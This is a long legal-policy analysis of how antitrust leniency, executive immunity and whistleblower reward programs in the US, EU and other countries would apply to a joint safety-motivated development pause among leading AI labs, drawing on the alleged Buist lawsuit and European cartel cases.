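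In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the four companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Dario Amodei's September 12 essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Hassabis connected the essay to a standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. Every factual source is a press report or an executive's public statement.

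The plaintiffs also cite the companies' discussion of antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed* (2026). The plaintiffs treat the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent.

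Their theory of harm is unusual because no price went up. They claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same monthly fee for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They concede that no product on sale has been affected yet, since development takes months and the alleged agreement dates from September. This weakens a claim for damages more than a request for an injunction.

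The plaintiffs' larger difficulty is proving an agreement. Executives who publicly share a rival's opinion have not necessarily promised to do anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs therefore also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July, and that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on September 15 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

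As of October 3, 2026, all four companies had been served and none had answered. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had set the first case conference for December 23. No court had ruled on whether the companies had made an agreement or whether one would be illegal.

### What the Division already knows

Type A leniency is available only if the Division has not already heard about the agreement from another source. If the labs announce a pause at a press conference, the news coverage would probably close Type A to all of them within the day. A lab could in theory become the first source by calling the Division the evening before, but it would then have to join its rivals the next morning in announcing an agreement it had just confessed to.

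An investigation also makes Type A leniency unavailable. Under the manual, staff may open a preliminary inquiry after considering whether there is reason to believe that a violation occurred, how much commerce it affects, whether another agency is already on the matter and whether the case merits the resources. An agreement among the largest AI developers would affect enough commerce. The labs might not learn of the inquiry until one of them asked for a marker.

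Type A leniency requires that the Division has not already received information about the reported conduct. It is probably unavailable for the agreement alleged in *Buist*, because the complaint and the press coverage of it are public. According to Law360, AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. That lobbying is different, because an official who hears a request for permission to make an agreement learns about a plan but does not learn that anyone has carried it out.

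Publicity does not rule out Type B leniency as readily, because Type B depends on whether the Division can already prove its case. Stolt-Nielsen obtained conditional leniency even though a newspaper story had already prompted an investigation. Unlike the European Union's policy, the American one has no rule limiting it to secret cartels.

If the labs had published a signed contract, the Division would already have most of the evidence it needed, since the agreement is itself the offense and the signatures would identify the parties. A lab that came forward with another copy would add nothing. Arguing that a conviction was still unlikely because the law on safety pauses is unsettled would fail, since a witness cannot resolve legal doubt and Type B also requires cooperation that advances the investigation.

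A lab would have more to offer if prosecutors suspected that safety was a pretext. A published contract does not show why the labs signed it, but an insider could supply evidence of motive, such as messages about keeping margins up or holding off a new rival. The public record in *Buist* contains even less evidence, since it consists of an essay and some approving replies. If the alleged working group exists and its members promised one another anything, the notes of its meetings would be far more useful to a prosecutor than everything in the complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have such notes. SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not name, might have little to offer beyond Musk's post.

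This opportunity may not last. If the plaintiffs survive a motion to dismiss, they can demand internal documents from all four companies, and the Division will see whatever becomes part of the public record.

### The lab that proposed the pause

The bar on leaders and originators is a problem for a joint pause, because someone usually proposes the pause by circulating a first draft or writing an essay. That person often wants credit for the idea, unlike the organizer of a price-fixing ring.

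The Division has read this bar narrowly. In their 2008 FAQs, Hammond and Barnett pointed out that the policy referred to *the* leader and *the* originator, so it excluded only a company that was clearly the single organizer or ringleader. If two companies jointly led a cartel, both remained eligible. The current condition keeps the words "the" and "clearly", so doubt about who led should help an applicant.

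Such doubt arises easily in *Buist*. Amodei's essay makes Anthropic the obvious candidate for originator, and the plaintiffs' account of offer and acceptance supports this. But Altman has said that OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the July employee statement, and Hassabis had proposed an industry body before the essay appeared. The plaintiffs also date the working group to July, and Alaga and Schuett had published a detailed scheme in 2023. A defense lawyer for Anthropic could use all of this to argue that the idea had no single originator.

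Several AI developers rent computing power from companies that also build frontier models, and the bar on coercion could matter more for those companies than for other labs. If one of them threatened to cut off a rival's computing power unless the rival joined the pause, that would be coercion. The company would then be ineligible for leniency, even if it were unclear who first proposed the pause.

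Whichever lab the bar excludes, the other members can still apply. The excluded lab can be reported but cannot protect itself by reporting first, which gives a lab a reason to let another make any proposal first. The excluded lab's partners also have one fewer competitor in trying to be the first to apply to the Antitrust Division.

### Discovery on the first day

Prompt reporting after discovery is the hardest leniency condition for a lab in a joint pause to meet. The reporting period starts when the company's board or lawyers learn of the conduct, and both would almost certainly know about a joint pause before anyone signed it.

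A lab could answer that it knew about the agreement but not that the agreement was illegal. The manual refers to discovery of "the illegal activity", so a lab whose lawyers had sincerely advised that a pause was lawful might say that it discovered a crime only when a court or the Division declared it one. But the definition of discovery depends on when the lawyers learned of the conduct, and ignorance of the law is seldom an excuse. Under the Division's current FAQs, the applicant must also prove that it reported promptly. That would be difficult for a lab with a written legal opinion from before the signing, and more difficult if the opinion mentioned a serious risk of per se treatment, as an honest one probably would.

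By publicly asking for a waiver, Amodei showed that Anthropic had seen an antitrust problem by September 12. If a court found that an agreement existed on that date, prosecutors could argue that the period for prompt reporting began then.

On this strict reading, a lab must report a pause agreement soon after signing it or lose its claim to leniency. It cannot wait a year and confess when a rival looks ready to defect. The same applies to its rivals if their lawyers also approved the deal. A joint pause that survived its first few months could therefore become harder to report each month, the opposite of what the argument about instability assumes.

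The promptness condition might not disqualify a lab, for two reasons. First, the Division wants cases, and "promptly" is loose enough for it to forgive a delay when the evidence is good. Labs might expect it to do so, and a lab that is unsure whether a rival could still qualify has to allow for the possibility. Second, the condition favors careless companies. If two chief executives agreed on a pause without telling their lawyers or boards, a company would count as discovering the agreement only when someone in its legal department found out, and it could still report in time.

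### Confessing to a disputed crime

A lab can obtain a marker while it is still unsure whether the pause was a crime, but to receive leniency, the lab itself must take the position that it was.

A leniency applicant must confess to an antitrust violation, which for a price-fixer is humiliating but accurate. A lab that paused in good faith would be giving up its best defense, the argument that a court should weigh the pause's safety benefits under the rule of reason. If that defense would have succeeded, the lab would gain only protection against a charge that was bound to fail, and subscribers could use its admission to sue. The confession would also have to be candid. OpenAI, for instance, would need to reconcile it with Altman's public view that no exemption was necessary, and lawyers for the other labs would cross-examine any OpenAI witness about his statement.

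A lab that only wanted to know whether a planned pause was lawful could seek official clearance beforehand. Applying for leniency is a poor way to find out, because the applicant has to admit to an antitrust violation.

### Five kinds of pause

The table below shows roughly which pause designs would qualify for leniency under these conditions. It assumes a single applicant that reports promptly, did not lead or coerce the others, and is willing to confess.

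| Kind of pause | Likely class | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pact | Type A | Nobody else has told the Division, and secrecy makes a criminal charge more plausible |
| Public pact, all terms published | Neither | The Division already has the agreement, and a criminal charge is unlikely |
| Public pact with undisclosed terms | Type B | The Division knows of the pact but needs an insider to prove the hidden part |
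| Separate contracts with a common auditor | Probably neither | Proof of an agreement among the labs is weaker, and the rule of reason is more likely to apply |
| Parallel pauses without agreement | Neither | Without an agreement there is no conspiracy |

A secret pact is the only kind of pause that fits both premises fairly well. Concealment suggests that the labs knew they were doing something wrong, and it keeps the Division from learning of the pact until one of them reports it. But secrecy suits a safety pause poorly, because labs would have to disclose the pause to reassure the public or draw in foreign developers, and verification requires outsiders who might talk. If the Division heard a rumor and opened an inquiry before any lab reported, the first lab to come forward would fall under Type B, and its executives would lose their automatic protection.

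Prosecutors are less likely to see a fully public pact as a crime, and a lab would have no new evidence of it to offer them. The exception is a pact whose published terms conceal a commercial motive, because an insider's evidence of that motive could support an application for Type B leniency.

Undisclosed terms would be common, since labs might announce a pause but keep the capability thresholds or the list of affected models confidential for security reasons. Prosecutors would want to know whether security was the real reason for the secrecy. If the labs had also agreed to hold subscription prices level during the pause, that side deal might count as a separate conspiracy. The Division would not have learned of it from the press release, so the first lab to report it could qualify for Type A leniency on that conspiracy even though the pause itself was public. Price fixing is also exactly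 the kind of crime the Division designed the program for.

If labs shared an auditor but had no contracts with one another, prosecutors would have to show that the labs had agreed among themselves. The Supreme Court inferred such an agreement in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had sent film distributors the same proposal in a letter that named all of them as recipients, and each had gone along with it. A clause that halts one lab's work when another lab's model fails would support the same inference, because it makes little sense unless every lab expects the others to sign. *Interstate Circuit* was also a civil case, and a criminal charge would be harder to win unless the labs had made promises to each other outside the contracts. Evidence of such promises could earn the first lab to report Type A leniency if the whole arrangement were secret, but more likely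 Type B if the contracts were public.

The auditor might also apply for leniency. Under the manual, any organization that reports its own participation in the conspiracy can apply, even if it is not a competitor. An auditor would be an excellent witness because it would hold test results and correspondence from every lab. The Division allows only one recipient per conspiracy, so the auditor's application could leave all the labs without leniency. However, prosecutors might treat the auditor as the organizer because of its central position.

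Parallel pauses raise the least difficulty. If Anthropic had stopped training for its own reasons after OpenAI did so in July, there would have been nothing to confess. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies that individually decide to slow down for safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But if the labs' staff had privately assured each other that they would stop together, the labs would have a secret pact, because a court can find an agreement in an exchange of assurances without a written contract.

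## Immunity for executives and rewards for employees who report

Any employee who knows about a joint pause can report it to the Antitrust Division, even if the company chooses not to, and some would have strong personal reasons to do so. Unlike shareholders, who risk only money, the executives who negotiated the pause risk prison. Since July 2025, an employee who helps convict a cartel can also collect a share of the fine.

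### Protection for executives and employees

Type A leniency automatically protects the company's current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate. Under Type B, protection is at the Justice Department's discretion, and anyone who seeks it must also admit their own wrongdoing and give help that advances the investigation.

Both provisions refer to current staff. Former employees get no automatic protection even under Type A and have to make their own arrangements with prosecutors. This could matter a lot in AI, where people often move between rival labs. Someone who negotiated a pause and then left for a startup might find that their old employer had confessed and that all its other negotiators had immunity.

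Executives at the labs that lose the race for leniency are in the worst position. Outside the leniency program, the Division includes protection for individuals in a deal with their company only in extraordinary circumstances and with written approval from the head of the Division. It typically asks for prison sentences for individuals. In *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, a speech published in March 2026, Glad, who runs the Division's criminal enforcement, said that the prison time courts imposed in its cases had risen by more than 1,200 percent in a year. He did not give the starting figure, which may have been very low.

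Glad said in *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, that approval from the company's lawyers would not be a defense. He added in a footnote that consulting lawyers in good faith beforehand can affect whether the Division brings charges. A policy director who joined pause talks with the general counsel's approval would have to rely on the Division's discretion not to prosecute.

### When executives and shareholders disagree

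Suppose a lab has joined a secret pause, and its lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance that the Division will uncover and prove it without the lab's help. If that happens, the company would pay $2 billion in fines and damages. If the lab reports first, it pays no fine but expects to pay customers $500 million. Silence costs the shareholders $200 million on average, so they would prefer it to reporting. For the chief executive, silence carries a 10 percent chance of conviction and perhaps prison. Type A leniency removes that risk, and the company, rather than the executive, pays the $500 million.

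The gap is narrower at a lab whose founders own much of the stock, because they would bear part of the cost of confessing. An executive who believes the pause is preventing a catastrophe might also accept some risk of prison.

If the Division then opens an investigation, Type A leniency is no longer available and the chance of conviction rises to 60 percent. Silence now costs shareholders $1.2 billion on average, so they would rather pay $500 million for Type B leniency. But the chief executive may now prefer silence, which still offers a 40 percent chance of escape. A corporate confession would give prosecutors the evidence against the people who made the agreement, and the Division might refuse to protect them.

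The loss of automatic protection therefore gives executives a reason to report either very early or not at all. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the board would seek advice from the executives who know most about the pause. Directors who took no part in the talks and have their own lawyers would be better placed to decide whether to report.

Even under Type A leniency, executives can lose their immunity if the company breaks the terms of its leniency letter. In the Stolt-Nielsen case, the Division revoked the company's leniency and then indicted the company and two of its managers.

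### An employee who applies alone

An executive who cannot persuade the board to report can apply for individual leniency. The conditions are much the same as for Type A, except that the executive does not have to make restitution or report promptly. Individuals have no equivalent of Type B. Those who apply too late can still ask for immunity or a non-prosecution agreement, which the Division grants case by case.

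Individuals have no duty to report promptly, so an executive could keep a pause secret for a year and still qualify for leniency, though the lab would probably have lost its own claim long before then. Anyone who helped arrange a pause could therefore still confess to it after every lab had lost the chance to qualify.

Such a confession would badly damage the employer, because the executive would take the only grant of leniency available and leave the lab and its other managers exposed to penalties. An executive might also threaten to apply alone to push a reluctant board into reporting.

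Most of a lab's staff would not need leniency, because a researcher who stopped a training run on instructions is very unlikely to become a defendant. Until 2025, such a person also had little to gain from reporting to the Division.

### The Whistleblower Rewards Program

The Division and the US Postal Service set up the Whistleblower Rewards Program under a memorandum they signed in May 2025, and the Justice Department announced it that July. The program pays individuals for original information that leads to a criminal fine or other criminal recovery of at least $1 million. The award is normally 15 to 30 percent of the money collected. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the fine can come from a conviction or from a deferred or non-prosecution agreement.

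King & Spalding, in the article by a former Division official who helped to launch the program, sets out who is excluded:

- People who coerced others to take part, or who were clearly the leader or originator. Other participants in the crime can collect.
- People who come forward only after receiving a grand jury subpoena or a similar personal demand.
- People who already have a duty to report the information, including as part of their employer's leniency application. Once a company has a marker, its own employees are therefore probably too late.
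- People whose information the Division or the postal investigators already had from another source.

The last exclusion covers only information the Division already has. An employee could still earn a reward for new information about a conspiracy already under investigation, such as an explanation of coded messages or evidence of intent. Several whistleblowers can share an award, but the total cannot exceed 30 percent. Someone who reports internally first and goes to the Division within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report.

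This makes rewards harder to rule out than leniency. A public announcement probably disqualifies a lab's staff from individual leniency, just as it disqualifies the lab from Type A leniency, but an employee with private messages about the labs' real motives would still have new information to offer for a reward.

The reward also depends on a criminal fine, so the employee gets nothing if the Division brings only a civil suit. The expected reward for reporting an openly declared safety pause is therefore small.

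The Division announced its first award on January 29, 2026. EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles, had bought another auction platform in 2020 and did not immediately stop the bid rigging and fake bids there. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, and the person who reported the scheme received $1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. Glad mentioned no other award in his March and May speeches.

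A case against AI labs could lead to a much larger award. A fine of $100 million, the Sherman Act maximum, would produce an award of $15 million to $30 million. King & Spalding expects awards in the hundreds of millions in the largest cartel cases, because courts can raise a fine to twice the gain or loss. Raising the fine this way would be difficult in a case about a pause, since prosecutors would have to put a value on models that nobody had built.

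In October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a separate program that pays an up-front award for fraud tips that lead to criminal charges. Antitrust whistleblowers have to wait for the fine before they receive an award.

### Whether a pause would affect the Postal Service

To earn a reward, a whistleblower must report a crime that affects the Postal Service. A&O Shearman's *New DOJ USPS Whistleblower Rewards Program For Antitrust tips* explains that the Division is using the Postal Service's existing legal power to pay for information. The condition comes from that power and has little to do with antitrust policy.

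The required connection to the mail can be slight. In the EBLOCK case, the auctions took place online, and the companies met the condition by mailing documents such as car titles. In his March speech, Glad said it is also enough to send or receive invoices or payments by mail, and he concluded that the program "implicates every industry". An AI pause could therefore meet the condition too, even though labs deliver their models over the internet and most subscribers pay by card.

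On that reading, a pause among large developers would probably qualify. A single business customer paying by mailed check might be enough of a connection, as might one lab mailing another a signed copy of the agreement. The Postal Service might also subscribe to one of the models and so have its own complaint. Labs could keep their own paperwork out of the mail, but they could not easily control how every customer pays.

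One reasonable objection is that an invoice for an AI subscription has a much weaker connection to a promise not to train the next model than a mailed invoice has to price-fixing. A price-fixing invoice carries the inflated price, so the mail helps to carry out the crime. The Division has little reason to be strict, because it wants more tips, but a whistleblower would take the risk of reporting before knowing whether the Division would accept the connection.

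### Two races to the Division

Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Glad returned to the subject in Chicago on September 22, 2026. He said that leniency and rewards each create their own "race to [the Division's] door", and that information received through one program can change what is still available through the other. He urged companies to seek a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish an internal investigation.

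He was talking about pricing software, but much of his reasoning also applies to a pause. A traditional cartel might involve a few sales executives with good reasons to keep quiet. When a scheme runs on software, engineers, data scientists, product managers and compliance staff may all see part of it, and Glad had warned in May that any of them could be the first to call the Division. Even more people would notice a pause, since it would affect everyone working on a halted model.

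The result depends heavily on who reports first. The table assumes that the pause was secret, that prosecutors consider it a crime, and that applicants meet the other conditions.

| First to reach the Division | What the lab can still obtain | What its other employees can still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | Type A leniency | Immunity if they cooperate, but probably no reward |
| An employee seeking only a reward | Type B leniency at best | A reward for further information; immunity at the Division's discretion |
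| An employee who receives individual leniency | A lower fine for cooperating | A reward for further information; immunity at the Division's discretion |
| A rival lab that receives leniency | A lower fine for cooperating | A reward for further information; immunity at the Division's discretion |

A lab that takes a marker secures its place in line for leniency and probably also ends its own employees' chance of a reward. Employees of other labs can still seek a reward for reporting the same agreement.

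Some evidence suggests that companies have noticed the rewards program. According to Kelley Drye's *Sean Farrell Quoted in GCR on Whistleblower Program’s Impact*, Sean Farrell, who led the Division's New York office for about three years, said the office received perhaps one or two markers in his time there before July 2025. In his last eight months it received "three very substantial" ones, which he attributed to the program. Farrell called this anecdotal, and numbers this small could easily be due to chance. The people who describe the race most vividly also have an interest in it, since officials want confessions and defense lawyers sell advice to companies worried about being late.

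### Protection from retaliation

The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act became law in December 2020. It forbids employers to fire, demote, suspend, threaten or harass workers for reporting a suspected antitrust crime to the federal government, a supervisor or someone in the company with authority to investigate. The law protects contractors and agents as well as employees, but not anyone who planned and initiated the violation.

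A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can sue in federal court if the department has not ruled within 180 days of the complaint. The remedies are reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

The Act protects a worker who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation, even if they are wrong about the law, but it does not cover purely civil violations. A researcher who reports a secret promise among rivals to withhold products would have a good claim to protection, even if prosecutors later decided against criminal charges. The claim would be weaker if the labs had published the whole agreement and the Division had already said that it saw no crime.

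Reinstatement is worth less in a small field. Colleagues might stop sharing their plans with a researcher who won back a job, and other labs might not hire someone known for reporting an employer. The Division takes steps to keep whistleblowers' names confidential, but an employer may still be able to identify someone who was one of five people in a meeting.

### What it costs to keep staff silent

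In *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005) argued that rewarding individuals who report, including a firm's own employees, can deter collusion more effectively than lowering fines for companies. When employees can earn a reward, a company that wants to keep a secret has to make silence more attractive than the reward to every employee who could prove the case.

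The cost of keeping employees silent rises with the number who know. Suppose the reward is $15 million and an employee sees a 10 percent chance of receiving it, so reporting is worth $1.5 million on average. If the employee would pay $1 million to avoid the damage to their career, the company must pay them at least another $500,000 to stay silent. That comes to $5 million for ten informed executives and $150 million for 300 researchers, which is more than the largest fine the Sherman Act itself allows. The rule that whistleblowers share an award does not reduce this total, because an employee who reports while everyone else stays silent expects to be the only one claiming.

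A lab could hardly offer such payments openly, since paying a witness to keep quiet may itself be a crime. Generous bonuses, or stock that employees lose if they leave, could have a similar effect. The company has to keep paying, because an employee could take a single payment and report anyway. An informed employee who quits or loses their job no longer has a reason to stay quiet, so a firm may keep people it would otherwise let go. Aubert and colleagues count distorted staff turnover among the possible side effects of reward programs.

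They also discuss harm to cooperation, which is the more serious concern for AI safety. Rewards tempt employees to present legitimate joint work as collusion, and companies may avoid such work for fear of being accused. Labs that exchange test results or warn each other about dangerous capabilities could face false reports. The American program limits the temptation by paying only out of a criminal fine, so a false report would normally earn nothing. Glad says that prosecutors check the accounts of paid witnesses against documents and other independent proof. But an accurate report can still concern conduct that is legal, and the labs would then have to go through an investigation to show that it was.

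Rewards give people another reason to keep incriminating evidence, according to Aubert and colleagues. A lab employee who saves a message about using the pause to hold off a new competitor might one day receive a reward of millions for it. The message might also protect the employee if prosecutors ever suspected them.

### Staff who oppose the pause and staff who support it

Employees at an AI lab could have reasons besides money to report a pause agreement. Some researchers would think the pause was delaying medical discoveries, helping foreign rivals or protecting the largest companies from competition, and they might report it without any reward. A civil suit would satisfy them too, because a court could order the labs to end the agreement even if nobody paid a criminal fine. They could instead leak the story or move to a lab outside the pause, but moving would leave the agreement in place.

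Only one such person has to act. If each of ten informed executives has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent. With 500 informed employees, it is about 92 percent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues influence one another. A loyal workforce might keep quiet for years, and then several people might come forward after a round of layoffs or the first subpoena.

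Supporters of a pause would see reporting it as destroying something valuable. The 1,200 or more lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement had asked for government help to pace AI development, so many of them would probably turn down a reward for ending a pause. But their public appeal did not commit them to protecting a private pact among companies. Some might object to a secret agreement, or report one if they found that the labs were using safety as an excuse to keep prices up. People who had helped negotiate the pact might also report it out of fear once they heard that a colleague had hired a lawyer.

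An employee who supported the pause and discovered that their own lab had secretly resumed training would have little reason to tell the Antitrust Division. The Division has no interest in enforcing a pause, and the report would expose the agreement the employee wanted to save. The employee would more naturally tell the auditor, the other labs or the press, but the 2020 Act would not cover those disclosures because it protects only reports to the government and within the company.

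Staff at an outside auditor might be the hardest to keep quiet. Any one of them might be able to document the whole arrangement, and Glad expressly includes consultants among the people who can claim rewards. The labs could not buy their loyalty with bonuses or stock without destroying the independence that made the auditor useful. The auditor could probably end its employees' eligibility by applying for leniency itself, but that would mean reporting the labs.

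## Leniency outside the United States and the European cases closest to a pause

A pause agreed in California would restrict competition in most of the countries where the labs sell their models, but American leniency would protect a lab only in the United States. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2022) describes leniency programs in more than forty jurisdictions in its leniency manual. The European Union's program matters most here because the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, has already fined companies for agreeing to limit technical development.

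### The European Commission's program

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development among its examples. The article exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary. Labs would claim this exemption for a joint pause. But the exemption does not cover an agreement that could eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned, which is a problem for a pause that includes every leading lab.

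The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its total turnover in the previous business year. It cannot fine or imprison individuals, although some member states can.

The European Commission has offered leniency since 1996 and now does so under a notice from 2006. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), the first company to report pays no fine if its evidence allows targeted inspections. It can also get immunity after the Commission has heard of the cartel, if the Commission still lacks enough evidence to find an infringement. Companies that report later get reductions if their evidence adds significantly to what the Commission already has. The first gets 30 to 50 percent off its fine, the next 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent. Most get reductions near the top of their range.

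Suppose a lab sells €1 billion of AI services a year in Europe and joins a pause that lasts two years. In a 2011 case about laundry detergents, the Commission based each company's fine on 16 percent of its annual sales for every year of the cartel, plus another 16 percent regardless of duration. Under that formula, the lab's fine would be €480 million. It would pay nothing if it reported first, €240 million to €336 million if it was the second to help, and at least €384 million if it was the fourth or later. The later reductions lower the fine for labs that fail to report first. They also give the remaining labs a reason to confess as soon as one has, so any lab that holds out would face several witnesses.

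The Commission grants markers too, usually for a month and sometimes longer in international cases. Before seeking a marker, a company's lawyer can ask anonymously whether some conduct would count as a secret cartel, without naming the industry. A more formal hypothetical application has to identify the sector, the countries and the approximate dates. With so few frontier labs, those details would nearly identify the applicant.

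An applicant must stop taking part in the cartel immediately after applying, unless the Commission wants it to appear to continue until the inspections. It must not tell the other members that it has applied. As of October 2022, the Commission had withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from the Italian tobacco processor Deltafina, which had told the other members about its application. A lab that warned its partners before reporting a pause could lose its immunity in the same way.

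Unlike the United States, the Commission does not require a company to report promptly after discovering the cartel, and it can grant immunity even to a company that led or originated the cartel. Only a company that coerced others is excluded, and the Commission had never rejected an immunity applicant on that ground. A lab that proposed a pause and kept to it for two years with its lawyers' approval would probably be ineligible in the United States, but it could still get immunity from the Commission. Its rivals would therefore have to keep worrying about a European report long after an American one had become unlikely.

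European courts do not triple damages. A company with immunity normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers. It owes other victims only what they cannot recover from the rest of the cartel. The Commission also tries to keep confessions away from plaintiffs. Applicants can type their statements into its online system, which leaves no copy on their own computers, and the Commission has intervened in American lawsuits to oppose disclosure. A lab facing a suit like *Buist* would value that help, but documents from the time of the agreement get much less protection than the confession.

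EU law protects employees better than the American policy does in one respect. It requires member states to shield an immunity applicant's current and former staff from national penalties if they cooperate. An executive who had negotiated a pause and then joined a rival would be covered.

### The limit to secret cartels

The European Commission's leniency notice applies only to secret cartels, according to the International Competition Network's *EU Anti cartel enforcement template* (2020). The Commission considers a cartel secret even if its members conceal only some of its elements from the public, customers or suppliers.

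If labs published their entire agreement, none of them could get immunity from the European Commission. The Commission could still fine them, because Article 101 prohibits open agreements as well as secret ones. In its 2003 *French Beef* decision, it penalized a buyers' cartel that had started out fairly openly. Full publication would therefore remove the incentive to race for immunity but not the risk of a fine, and cautious labs might refuse to sign.

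Few pauses would be that open. If labs kept terms such as the capability thresholds confidential, the Commission would have to decide whether those terms were elements of a cartel. A threshold that determines when every lab must stop is probably such an element. Labs could largely solve this problem by sending the Commission an unredacted copy, since a company is unlikely to earn immunity with evidence the Commission already has.

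The agreement alleged in *Buist* might count as partly secret, because nobody has published any promises that the companies' working group may have made.

### The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada

These four countries also give the first company to report the best terms, but they differ in how they treat everyone else.

| | First company to report | Later applicants | Maximum prison term for individuals |
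|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Immunity if no investigation has begun, including for cooperating current and former staff | Reduced fines | 5 years |
| Japan | No administrative fine if no investigation has begun, and no referral of the company or its cooperating staff for prosecution | Reductions that depend on place in line and cooperation | 5 years, though courts have usually suspended sentences |
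| South Korea | No administrative fine, and normally no referral to prosecutors | Half off for the second company, nothing for the rest | 3 years |
| Canada | Immunity from prosecution, including for cooperating current staff | Lower fines for companies that plead guilty | 14 years |

South Korea's rules come closest to the all-or-nothing race that the argument about instability depends on. A lab that expected two rivals to report there would gain little by reporting after them.

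Executives who announced a pause would face different personal risks in Britain and Canada. The British cartel offense covers agreements to limit supply or production, but individuals do not commit it if the companies publish the relevant details in an official gazette before carrying out the agreement. Individuals also have a defense if they did not intend to conceal the arrangement from customers or the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), or if they took reasonable steps beforehand to get legal advice on it. Executives who announced a pause after taking legal advice would be unlikely to go to prison in Britain, although the CMA could still fine their companies.

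Canada's offense has no comparable exception for publicity. It covers agreements between competitors to "prevent, lessen or eliminate" the production or supply of a product, which closely fits a joint pause. The labs would have to argue that the restriction was a necessary part of a broader lawful agreement.

Prosecutions in these countries usually concern more ordinary cartels. In 2026, for example, Japanese officials raided the country's four largest brewers in a criminal price-fixing investigation, according to Morrison Foerster.

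### Filing in several places at once

Applying to one competition authority does not hold a company's place in the leniency queue at any other, even within the EU, where the Commission and the national authorities share the power to enforce Article 101. A company that files a full application in Brussels can protect its place in the member states with short summary applications, but only if the cartel affects more than three of them. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United States each require their own application.

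Two detergent makers, Unilever and Henkel, sought leniency in a different order in Paris than in Brussels. According to the French competition authority's *Décision n° 11-D-17 du 8 décembre 2011* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2011), Unilever applied in Paris on March 4, 2008, and Henkel followed on April 28. Henkel then applied in Brussels on May 13, well over a year before Unilever did. The French and European cases covered overlapping conduct, but the authorities treated them as separate cartels.

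Each company therefore won the race for immunity in only one of the two cases. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Laundry detergents cartel* (2011) reports that Unilever avoided a French fine of €248.5 million, while Henkel paid €92.3 million. In Brussels, Henkel paid nothing and Unilever paid €104 million.

A report in one country can also expose the other members elsewhere. The Commission expects applicants to waive confidentiality when they first apply, so that officials can exchange their evidence with the other authorities they have approached. Authorities that received no application can open their own cases once inspections become public. If the Commission finds an infringement, its decision is binding proof in national courts across the EU, and customers who sue need to prove only their losses.

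A lab that learned of a rival's report would probably check immediately where the rival had not yet applied, since it might still be the first to apply in South Korea even if the rival had applied first in the United States. A lab planning to report therefore has good reason to apply everywhere on the same day, despite the expense.

### Three cartels that grew out of environmental or technical cooperation

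In each of three European cases, companies working together on an environmental or technical matter made an unlawful agreement, and one of them reported it.

| | Detergents | Car emissions | Vehicle recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the decision | 2011 | 2021 | 2025 |
| Duration | About 3 years | Just over 5 years | More than 15 years |
| Company that reported | Henkel | Daimler | Mercedes-Benz, as Daimler is now called |
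| Fines imposed by the Commission | €315.2 million | €875.2 million | About €458 million |
| Fine the reporting company avoided | Not given in the Commission's announcement | About €727 million | About €35 million |

**Detergents.** The cartel began with a trade association's plan to make washing powder less wasteful by reducing doses, weight and packaging. *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 13 kwietnia 2011 r* (2011), the Polish version of the European Commission's official summary, reports that Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever also agreed not to use the plan to gain an advantage over one another and to keep market shares as they were. They cut back on promotions and promised not to lower prices when they made their products smaller. In late 2004 they agreed on a direct price increase, with the market leader in each country moving first.

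Labs that jointly paused work might want a similar assurance that none of them would take the others' customers during the pause. The Commission did not object to the environmental plan itself. According to *Antitrust*, WiredGov's copy of the Commission's announcement, officials concluded that the plan's goal did not require the companies to coordinate prices. Happi reported that Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, saw no need to punish the trade association and praised its environmental work.

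Procter & Gamble paid €211.2 million after a 50 percent leniency reduction, and Unilever paid €104 million after a 25 percent reduction. Both also received a 10 percent reduction for settling. Henkel said it had discovered the cartel in an internal audit in 2008, three years after the cartel ended.

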